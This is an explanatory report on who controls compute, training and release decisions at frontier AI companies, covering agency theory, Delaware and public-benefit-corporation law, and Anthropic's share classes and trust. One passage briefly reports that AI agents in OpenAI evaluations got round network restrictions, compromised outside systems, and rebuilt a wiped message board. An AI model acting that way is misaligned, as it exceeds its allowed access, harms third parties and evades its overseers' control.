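# Who decides on computing power and model releases at frontier AI companies

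## The decisions, the people who make them and the rights they hold

Frontier AI companies develop some of the most capable AI models in existence. The best-known independent ones are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A frontier company's main input is compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them and the time the company can use them. Companies use compute for training runs, which create or improve a model, and for inference, which means running a finished model for customers or staff.

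Frontier AI companies have to decide how much compute to buy, how to allocate it, which models to train and which to release. Company law, contracts and the company's own rules spread these decisions among managers, directors, shareholders, suppliers and governments. The person who can hold back a release is often not the person who signed the data centre contract, so finding out who is in charge means looking at each decision separately.

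### Seven decisions, in order

A company first raises capital, then contracts for compute, divides it among research, training and customers, and starts a training run. If the model turns out well, staff use it inside the company (internal deployment), and later the company makes it available to people outside (release, or external deployment). After release, the company can still restrict or withdraw the model. The table shows the usual pattern for an American company with outside investors, though individual companies depart from it, sometimes substantially.

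| Decision | Who normally decides | Who else has a say | How far the company can go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise capital | The board, on a proposal from management | Shareholders, if the new shares require a change to the charter; the new investors, who negotiate terms | Hardly: investors keep the rights they bargained for until they agree to give them up |
| Contract for compute | Management negotiates; the board approves the large contracts | The supplier; lenders; the state, through permits and export rules | Hardly, where the company has promised to pay whether or not it uses the capacity |
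| Divide the compute | The chief executive and the heads of research and product | The board, through the budget; customers with guaranteed capacity | Easily, week by week, though lost research time stays lost |
| Start a training run | Management, under the company's safety framework (its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards) | The board, for the largest runs; the state, where a law applies | The company can stop on any day, and loses the compute it has spent |
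| Deploy internally | Management, often the research leaders | Hardly anyone: few outsiders know in time | The company can switch the model off; whatever the model has already done remains |
| Release | Management, sometimes with a board committee | The state; cloud companies that resell the model | If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can cut off access; if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model), it cannot recall them |
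| Restrict or withdraw | Management | The state; customers, through their contracts | Easily, at some cost in customers and reputation |

The decisions near the top bind the company longest, and hardly anyone treats them as safety decisions. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and has obligations of $518 billion for the coming years, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, a September 2026 account of the prospectus for its planned share sale. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion after reading the published version. At the end of June 2026, the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Even the lower estimate is about four times that total, so future sales or investors have to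 cover the rest. They may well do so, since revenue was $16.3 billion in six months, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. But the commitments give the company a standing reason to release models, one that the people at the release meeting did not choose.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a release is the last of possibly hundreds of decisions, and that a record of who decided has to cover the earlier ones that made the release inevitable, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A decision that nobody can reverse is under control only if somebody can prevent it beforehand.

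AI models can also harm outside companies before anyone decides to release them. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

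### Profits and votes

People can hold two kinds of rights in a company. Return rights entitle the holder to a share of the profits or of the proceeds of a sale. Control rights let the holder make, veto or reverse a decision, or choose the people who make it. In a simple company, each share carries one vote and an equal portion of the profits, so shareholders hold both kinds of rights in the same proportion. A company can change that proportion by issuing share classes, which are categories of shares with different voting and return rights.

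Tern, an invented company, has 1,000 shares. Outside investors hold 900 Class A shares with one vote each, and the founder holds 100 Class B shares with 20 votes each. Every share earns the same profit. The investors therefore get 90% of the profits but hold 900 of the 2,900 votes, or 31%. The founder gets 10% of the profits and holds 69% of the votes.

Tern has $10 billion to spend. It can buy capacity to serve paying customers, with an expected return of $12 billion, or it can attempt a very large training run, with an expected return of $9 billion and a good chance of producing the best model in the world. Choosing the run lowers the expected return by $3 billion, of which the investors lose $2.7 billion and the founder loses $0.3 billion. If that chance of having the best model is worth more than $300 million to her, she will want the run.

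Now suppose Tern has a finished model that would earn $5 billion, and the founder thinks it is dangerous. Holding it back costs her $0.5 billion and the investors $4.5 billion. Because her share of the votes exceeds her share of the profits, she can choose caution while the investors bear most of the loss. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so nobody can call such a structure safe or reckless without knowing who holds the votes and what that person wants.

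Some AI companies have deliberately separated voting power and the right to appoint the board from ownership. Reuters reported that Anthropic's prospectus provides for a single founders' share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters. At OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints the board of a for-profit company that it only partly owns.

### When the manager spends other people's money

Tern's founder faces what economists call an agency problem. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves delegating some authority to decide. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The resulting agency costs are what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct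 (bonding), and the loss that remains despite both.

Jensen and Meckling's central example is a manager who owns a whole firm and then sells part of it. While he owns everything, a dollar of the firm's money spent on his own comfort costs him a dollar. Once he owns 95%, it costs him 95 cents, and he spends more. The same dollar costs Tern's founder 10 cents. Their list of things a manager might overspend on includes plush offices, gifts to charity and "a larger than optimal computer to play with".

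They also worked out who pays. Let α be the fraction the manager keeps, V\* the value of the firm when he owns all of it, and V′ its lower value after the sale, when his spending has risen. Buyers who foresee the change will pay only (1 − α)V′ for their part. The manager ends up with that payment plus his own remaining stake:

(1 − α)V′ + αV′ = V′

The founder bears the whole fall in value, V\* − V′. If Tern would be worth $100 billion under a sole owner (V\*) and $94 billion with a founder who indulges herself (V′), investors pay $84.6 billion for their 90% and she keeps shares worth $9.4 billion. She ends up $6 billion poorer than she would have been at V\*, while the investors lose nothing because they paid a price based on the lower value.

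Investors may already be pricing in the decisions they expect Anthropic to make. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some could discount its stock because the company must weigh a public purpose against investors' returns.

The result depends on share buyers being able to predict, at least on average, how the manager will behave, which is hard when the manager may approve a kind of training run nobody has tried. It also covers only losses to shareholders. People who own no shares get no discount to compensate them for the risk that a model will harm them. So even if the share price fully reflects the founder's freedom to act, it doesn't include the risk to the public.

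Perquisites are also the lesser worry at a frontier AI company. Jensen and Meckling thought the most important conflict was probably that a manager stops bothering to search for new ventures. At an AI company, a manager seems more likely to do the opposite and pursue the most ambitious venture available with other people's money. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a model by the economists Aghion and Bolton that fits this better. The manager in the model enjoys private benefits that she cannot share with investors, such as the satisfaction of pursuing a vision for the company. She may pursue these benefits at the expense of profit if she has all the control, while an investor with all the control may pursue profit even when doing so destroys benefits worth more than the money gained.

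### Deciding what the contract left out

In practice, investors cannot write a contract with a clause for every training run and every release. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguished the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights that cover everything else, and defined ownership as holding the residual rights. In their simplest illustration, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If the book sells well and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract does not cover, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it.

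This right to decide whatever contracts and law have left open is called residual control, and it affects behaviour long before any dispute. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) imagine a chef on a yacht who can learn a special cuisine. Learning it would cost him 100, and the cuisine is worth 240 to one rich customer and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer. He expects a third of the 240, or 80, which is less than his cost, so he does not learn. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef bargains only with the customer. He expects half, or 120, and learns. Only the ownership of the yacht differs between the two cases. An AI company that fits its software to one supplier's chips is in the chef's position, and has the same reason to care who owns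 the assets it depends on.

Hart and Moore define an owner's power solely as the ability to exclude others from the asset. Researchers at a frontier company cannot do their work without a large cluster of chips, so whoever controls access to the cluster has power over them. But Hart observes that buying a coal mine gains the buyer little if its manager is indispensable, because she can still demand a huge raise for doing what he wants. Similarly, researchers who are hard to replace and might leave together have some control over the company, even if they own no shares in it.

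Hart and Moore also note that control rights and profit rights need not go together, and that a firm that only wants part of another's verifiable profits can get them by contract. It needs ownership only if it wants control. An investor who buys a large share of an AI company's profits may therefore get no say in its decisions.

Missing clauses cause problems in any industry. In Hart's main example, a power plant signs a long contract for coal and finds ten years later that ash content matters, but the contract sets no limit on it. The plant at least knew it was buying fuel, whereas an AI company commits money to a training run before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. When OpenAI wiped the message board that its agents had been using in 2026, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. An investment agreement or compute contract is unlikely to have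 a clause for that, so somebody had to decide what to do without one.

In the formal models of Grossman, Hart and Moore, when a situation arises that the contract does not cover, both parties recognize it, have the same information, and bargain their way to an efficient decision. Ownership changes only how they divide the gain, and therefore how much each invests beforehand. These assumptions fit frontier AI companies poorly. Managers know more about a new AI model than directors do, directors know more than investors, and the people whom a bad release would hurt take no part in the bargaining. Whoever holds residual control may therefore determine what happens to the AI model as well as who profits from it.

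Aghion and Bolton proposed letting control shift depending on events. Contracts between start-ups and venture capitalists often work this way. In a study that Hart describes, the economists Kaplan and Strömberg found that the investor may gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level, and gives up most of that control if the company does very well. An AI company could similarly transfer a decision to another body once a model reaches a dangerous capability. Outsiders would need to be able to verify that trigger, as accountants can verify earnings. If nobody had thought to test for the capability, the decision would stay with whoever already held it, because nobody could verify that the model had reached the trigger.

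According to *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, the Hart-Moore model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do, although firms own nearly all the productive assets they use. This objection to the whole approach has practical consequences for AI, because the chips and model weights belong to a corporation or its suppliers. When the owner is a legal entity, saying that the owner decides does little to identify the people who make the decision. For companies incorporated in Delaware, such as Anthropic, state law determines who decides on the company's behalf.

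### What directors owe

Grossman and Hart describe shareholders as a group that has control and delegates it to the board, but section 141(a) in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter gives the board itself the authority to manage the corporation's business or direct its management. The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) calls it a cardinal precept that directors, not stockholders, do this. Shareholders can usually remove directors by majority vote, with or without cause, but they cannot order the board to start or cancel a training run.

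The section allows the charter (the certificate of incorporation) to override its default rules. The charter can give the board's powers to another person, let one class of shares elect particular directors, or give a director more than one vote on a given matter. If the founders and investors agreed, it could give a single named director the go/no-go decision on a training run, which is the formal decision to start, continue or stop it.

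Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care, which the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation's benefit and to keep private interests out of their decisions. They must also make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for complying with the law, and they may not break the law to make a profit. The duty of care requires them to make decisions on adequate information. Courts look at how much time the directors had, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they asked for expert advice. The usual test is gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A corporation's charter may free directors from paying damages for breaches of care, but not for breaches of loyalty.

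The business judgment rule also protects directors. If most of them have no conflicting interest, and they act with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess their decision, even if it turns out badly. The court looks mainly at how they reached it. A board that studies a $50 billion compute contract, signs it and ruins the company has very likely broken no duty. The rule also covers a board that delays a profitable model for six months because it judges that a disaster would cost shareholders more.

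Two legal details matter more for AI companies than for most. Directors are fully protected when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers, so a board can satisfy the law while hearing about a model only from the people who want to release it. Deals with insiders also have their own rules. If a controlling shareholder sells the company compute, the Delaware Code shields the deal from fiduciary claims if any one of three conditions is met: an informed committee of at least two disinterested directors, with the power to reject the deal, approves it in good faith and without gross negligence; an informed majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders approves it; or the deal is fair. The current statute is more lenient than the State of Delaware's guide, which still describes close court review of major deals of this kind even with such protections in place.

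### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with an additional duty. Under section 365 in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. A PBC board may therefore hold back a profitable model for the public's sake, while an ordinary board would need a reason tied to the stockholders' interests.

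It is much harder to make a PBC board do anything. According to the incorporation documents quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". A board could claim to be doing that whether it raced ahead or stopped. The statute requires only that the decision be informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless directors have a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise, a failure to balance competing interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty. A charter with the usual exemption from damages will therefore protect them from having to pay.

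Hardly anyone can sue, either. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people the public benefit is meant for. Only shareholders can sue, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Mint cites people familiar with Anthropic's plans who expect a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. At the lower figure, a 2% stake would be worth $30 billion. Listing on a stock exchange would lower the threshold to $2 million, which any mid-sized fund could afford. But the board must balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests, so the fund might just as well sue because the company had been too careful.

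A PBC also has few reporting duties. It must tell its stockholders at least every two years what goals it set for the public benefit and how far it met them. It need not tell the public or hire an outside assessor unless its charter or bylaws require that. PBC status protects directors who want to put the public first but does almost nothing to make other directors do so, so the power to choose the directors matters more than the status itself. The statute therefore gives little support to Axios's claim that Anthropic's PBC status is a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

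### Five questions for any decision

The same questions work for a financing round, a compute contract or a release. Tern's $10 billion training run can serve as the case.

1. Who proposes it? At Tern the head of research does, and the same person estimated the return. Whoever proposes also chooses which alternatives the board gets to see.
2. Who approves it? The answer should be a name and a document. Tern's charter gives the power to the board, but if the board approved only an annual compute budget, the chief executive approved the run.
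3. Who can veto it? Advisers and evaluators who can object but not block do not count. Rosenbacke and colleagues add a useful test: has anyone ever used the veto, or at least rehearsed it in front of an independent observer? Until then it is only a claim.
4. Who can replace the approver? With 69% of the votes, Tern's founder can remove a director who says no. Every director knows this when the vote comes.
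5. Who bears the loss? If the run fails, the investors carry 90% of it and the founder 10%, while the compute supplier has its money either way. If the run succeeds and the model does serious damage, much of the loss falls on people who appear nowhere in the first four answers.

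## Finding out who elects and removes the board

At Tern, every director knows that the founder can remove them. At a real company, an outsider can usually find out who holds that power from the charter and the prospectus. The charter creates the share classes and sets their rights. The prospectus, which a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, describes those rights, names the large shareholders and lists the risks to buyers. A private company has no prospectus, but outsiders can often still get its charter. Willison found that Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies, had obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware and shared it online.

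### How to read a charter

The first step is to list every share class, with its holders, votes and claim on profits. The next is to record, for each board seat, who can elect the person in it and who can remove them. A class with no general votes may still have the sole right to fill certain seats.

The next step is to find out who can change these rules. In Delaware, amending a charter normally takes a board resolution, a majority of all the votes, and a separate majority of any class whose special rights the change would harm. A charter may set a higher threshold. It may also provide that a right lapses on a certain date or after an event such as a sale of the shares or the departure of a named person, so the last step is to check what ends each right.

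A company can change even its stated purpose. Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison, and later versions changed this to humanity's long-term benefit.

Old drafts of a prospectus also help, because they show which rights were added during drafting. American companies can submit drafts to the regulator confidentially, and the drafts become public later. According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), Anthropic's first draft gave the founders no special share and left control with a trust that elects most of the board. A later draft added the founders' 50.1% of the vote, with no expiry date.

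### Anthropic's five share classes

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, amended it on 2 November, and then listed its shares on Nasdaq. The table lists the rights set out on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
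| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | None |

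Classes T and F have one share each. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, according to The Tech Portal. The founders' 50.1% decides the other three, along with shareholder proposals and most other matters put to a general vote. The trust's power and the founders' power apply to different decisions, so it would be a mistake to add them together as if they were parts of one vote, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out.

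People who buy Class A shares cannot decide any of these matters if the founders agree among themselves. Anthropic warns them that they generally cannot affect a result "regardless of how they vote".

The holders of Class N include Amazon and Google, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each has a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. A stake that large would normally bring considerable influence over a board. If a partner sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes, but those votes come out of the 49.9% that all Class A holders divide. Founder LLC keeps its 50.1%, as it does when Anthropic issues new shares.

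### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and chose the first trustees. Anthropic wants trustees who have no financial interest in the company and who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Under the rules it announced in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and the sitting trustees elect new ones, so shareholders don't vote for trustees.

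Four of the trust's five seats are filled, Lichtenberg reported. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Bernanke and Stubbs joined in 2026. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which is hard to dispute given these four biographies. The trustees could hire technical advisers, but they would have to know when they needed them.

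In its prospectus, Anthropic states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that they cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They would have to go through the board. If the four directors they elected were unwilling to act, the trustees could replace those directors and hope that the new ones voted to dismiss him.

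Four out of seven is a majority of one, so one doubtful director among the four could prevent his removal if the three directors outside that group backed him. With four trustees, the trust can also tie two to two.

The trust is more useful for deterring executives than for managing the company. An executive who wants to release a model over the safety staff's objections has to consider whether four directors would accept the release, and whether the trustees would keep those directors on the board if they did. This deterrent works only if the trustees hear about the objections.

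### Seven founders with one share

The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (Anthropic's president and the chair of its board), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each member has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct 50.1% of the votes. The founders also hold Class A shares, so if all seven vote together, their total is probably 55% or more, which could matter wherever the charter requires more than a bare majority.

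If no majority of the founders can agree, Founder LLC must split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders split theirs, so ordinary shareholders would decide. Legal 500 praised this solution, which gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences in private.

In August, Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. A month later, CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reported that the founders' voting plan was modeled on that of Palantir, the data-analysis company. It said the founders would keep their 50.1% as long as three of them retained a minimum number of Anthropic shares. According to Lichtenberg, a founder can give away 98% of her shares and keep her say, so the minimum must be small.

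The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Until then, departures concentrate power, since three members can direct the vote when five remain, and two can when three remain. The good sense of the present seven is therefore not enough to judge the arrangement by, because control could pass to the two or three who stay longest.

Once Class F is gone, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust will still elect the majority, because its share has no end date. KSL reported that the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. In Delaware, shareholders can normally remove directors on such a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct.

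Anthropic also planned for the possibility of losing the trust. If someone with no commitment to its mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit. This is a weak safeguard because PBC directors may decide for themselves how to balance profit and purpose, so the new holder could choose directors who favoured profit.

### What "controlled company" status changes

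Nasdaq calls a company "controlled" when one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power to elect directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for pay and nominations, but it still needs an independent audit committee.

Anthropic has used little of this freedom so far. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, most of its directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees. The exception is the nominations and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. This is significant because such committees normally propose board candidates and changes to the board's rules.

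Accounts differ on where the status comes from. KSL and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* attribute it to the trust's power over the board. Legal 500 suggests that Anthropic's lawyers arranged for the Class F share to be issued just before the offering so that the company would have the status as soon as trading began. If the trust's power is enough by itself, Anthropic can keep using the exemptions long after the founders leave.

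### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust keeps its power only while at least one of those groups wants it to.

He presumably means that the two groups can remove or change the trust's powers, since the founders win ordinary shareholder votes without any help. Under Delaware's normal rules, the two groups could not do this. To take away the trust's right to elect directors, they would first need a resolution from the board, where the trust has filled four of the seven seats. They would then need a majority of the general votes, which the founders have, and the consent of Class T as a separate class, which means the trust's own consent. The trust can therefore block the change both at the board and in the Class T vote.

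So the claim can be true only if Anthropic has written an exception into its charter or its agreement with the trust. It has done so before. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a safeguard that let a large enough majority of stockholders override the trustees. The required majority was to grow as experience accumulated and the technology became more powerful. The safeguard gave stockholders a way out of what the paper calls "a kind of modest experiment".

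Critics thought stockholders might be able to override the trust too easily. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. At the time, the trust elected only some of the board.

The new Class E employee shares fit thezvi's reading. They carry no claim on profits and no general vote, so Anthropic must have created them for some particular purpose, which Popular AI describes as voting on "specified protections". That could well include voting to override the trust. But the employees' vote might equally be an extra safeguard that prevents the founders from weakening the trust without the staff's agreement. The cover of the prospectus is compatible with both explanations.

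The claim is plausible, but the cover does not prove it. A reader can settle this by checking the charter's list of Class E matters to see who can propose each change, what majority it takes, and whether the trust has to consent. The answers matter most in a dispute over slowing down. Many employees hold Anthropic shares, so if the trust wanted to delay a profitable model, the people with the power to override it might lose money from the delay.

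### How little the founders need to own

In *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (2000), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk, Reinier Kraakman and George Triantis worked out when someone who controls a company but owns a small part of it will choose the less valuable of two options.

Let a be the controller's share of the returns. Each option has a total value V, which includes a private benefit B that only the controller enjoys. The shareholders divide the rest, V − B, and the controller takes a fraction a of it. Her own gain is therefore:

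a(V − B) + B

Suppose option 1 has the higher total value and option 2 gives her the larger private benefit. Setting her gain from one against her gain from the other shows that she prefers option 2 whenever:

V₁ − V₂ < ((1 − a)/a) × (B₂ − B₁)

The left side is the value that her choice destroys. On the right, (1 − a)/a is the most value, in dollars, that she is willing to destroy for each extra dollar of private benefit. This limit is one dollar if she owns half the company and nine dollars if she owns a tenth.

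The founders' holdings in the amended prospectus, as listed by Financial Express, add up to about 1.70 billion Class A shares, worth roughly $141 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. The total includes some options and other shares that the founders do not own outright, so it may overstate their stake. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at that price counting existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which also counts shares it may have to issue later. Those values imply about 13.3 billion and 18.1 billion shares, and the table shows the founders' fraction of each.

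| Who decides | a, existing shares | (1 − a)/a | a, fully diluted | (1 − a)/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven founders | 12.8% | 6.8 | 9.4% | 9.6 |
| Any four founders | about 7.3% | 12.6 | about 5.4% | 17.6 |
| All seven, after giving away 80% | 2.6% | 38 | 1.9% | 52 |

The table has a row for four founders because four are enough to direct the Class F share, and those four do not bear the other three's losses. The last row reflects the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge seems reassuring because it suggests that money is not their main motive, but it also removes most of what they would lose by making a bad decision for the company, while their votes stay at 50.1%. The reduction in their losses matters less if they care about the charities' money as much as their own, because they would still feel the loss on shares they had given away.

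Suppose a rival offers to buy Anthropic for $60 billion more than its shares are worth, and the founders together value staying independent at $10 billion. Founder LLC can refuse because a merger normally needs a shareholder vote. Refusing would lose shareholders $60 billion and preserve the founders' $10 billion benefit, for a net loss of $50 billion. That is below the limit of 6.8 × $10 billion, or $68 billion, so the founders refuse. They lose about $7.7 billion through their own shares, and the other shareholders lose about $52.3 billion.

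They would accept if the premium exceeded $78 billion. Once they had given away 80% of their shares, it would take about $390 billion.

The result is the same whatever the $10 billion consists of. The founders may like running a famous company and hate the idea of working for someone else, or they may believe that the buyer intends to release a model they are holding back because it is dangerous. The formula includes only the effects on shareholders and the controller. If the model would do $200 billion of damage to everybody else, refusing to sell is plainly right, but it still appears in the calculation as a $50 billion loss. As at Tern, the gap between votes and ownership protects costly safety decisions and self-serving ones equally.

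The trustees are an extreme case because they have no financial stake, so a is zero and there is no limit to the value they might give up for something they want. Anthropic intended this, because people with no stake can put safety first without losing money. It also means that the trustees can't learn of their mistakes by losing money themselves.

The formula applies most directly to matters that shareholders vote on, which do not normally include training runs and releases. The founders influence those decisions as managers, and the trust's directors can overrule them. If those directors are willing to act, the multiples in the table overstate the founders' freedom over a release.

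### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through Class B shares with ten votes each. In 2025 he had about 61% of the votes and about 13% of the shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a similar arrangement at Alphabet, Google's parent. Together they had a little over half the votes that year and about 12% of the shares. At both companies (1 − a)/a is about 7, close to the figure for Anthropic's founders today.

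Zuckerberg can elect all of Meta's directors, and Page and Brin together can elect all of Alphabet's, but Anthropic's founders fill three of seven seats. Lichtenberg also likens Anthropic to the New York Times, where the owning family's special shares elect about 70% of the directors. However, Anthropic's founders can sell nearly all their shares and keep 50.1% of the votes, while Zuckerberg, Page and Brin lose voting power when they sell shares, because a ten-vote share loses its extra votes when a founder sells it.

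Some companies with ten-vote shares have also issued shares with no votes, which founders can sell without losing voting power. Alphabet has had them since 2014. Meta announced a similar plan in October 2026, to take effect in January, and a shareholder challenged it in court within a week, according to Legal 500. Each shareholder would get one non-voting share for every share they own. If Zuckerberg then sold all his non-voting shares, he would have about 6.5% of Meta's equity and still have 61% of the votes. He would be willing to destroy about $14 of value for a dollar of private benefit, up from about $7.

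SpaceX, which now contains the AI company xAI, listed in June 2026 and concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Musk is unusual because he owns so much of the company. Estimates before the listing gave him around 40% of SpaceX, which would put his figure at about 1.5. By this measure, his interests are closer to his shareholders' than Zuckerberg's are. But he doesn't have six co-founders to persuade, and his closeness to shareholders doesn't help members of the public harmed by a model.

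The timing of such arrangements matters legally. The founders of the internet company Cloudflare tried to strengthen their control seven years after it went public, which led to a case in a Delaware court. Anthropic's founders had their arrangement in place before the company sold shares to the public, so buyers at least knew the terms.

### For and against founder control

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The claim has some merit. They left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since, and they know more about the technology than most fund managers. A company that may have to give up a lot of revenue to avoid a disaster also needs protection from shareholders who would sell it, or replace its directors, after one bad quarter. And because Anthropic has seven founders, it does not depend on one person's judgment.

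Investors seem willing to accept such arrangements. Of the companies that went public in America in 2025, 41% had more than one class of shares, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the difference may have nothing to do with who controlled the companies, because founders can insist on extra votes mainly when investors are desperate to invest. Anthropic sold its shares above its initial price range, but nobody knows what they would have fetched with ordinary votes.

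At Meta, the founder's votes let management ignore shareholders who were asking for more caution. The Straits Times recounts that the company spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. People who defend founder control on safety grounds tend to assume that investors always push for less caution.

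It is also unclear how Anthropic's founders would use their freedom. thezvi, who is sympathetic to their aims, thought the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic does warn buyers that it may make decisions against their financial interests in the short, medium or long term. Such a warning protects the company from lawsuits whether or not it ever makes such a decision.

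Critics of the trust include Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard, who count only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors, according to Fortune (2026): Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's failed badly, and OpenAI's has broken down once. Three cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that guardians and managers can come into serious conflict.

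A company can limit founder control without eliminating it. It could let the founders' share expire after seven years unless the other shareholders renew it. It could limit the extra votes to mergers and changes to the charter, or suspend them whenever the founders have a personal interest in the result. It could also require the founders to keep a minimum share of the returns. With a 5% minimum, they would not be willing to destroy more than $19 of value for a dollar of private benefit. For Anthropic's founders, that limit would be $38 or more after they have given away what they promised.

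Outsiders can watch for signs that the present arrangement is failing. One would be a trust seat that stays empty for a year. Another would be a trust that only ever elects directors the managers suggested. The clearest sign would be the founders using the Class F share to vote for a deal with one of themselves or for a change that weakens the trust.

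## Putting a nonprofit in control: OpenAI

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC and appoints all of its directors. Unlike Anthropic's trust, it also owns a large part of the company, about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI has had three structures since 2015 and abandoned a plan for a fourth.

### The nonprofit and the profit cap

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders to vote out its directors, but it also can't raise money by selling shares. Musk gave $38 million in the early years, which buys little compute by the field's standards. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and the nonprofit's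 board controlled it.

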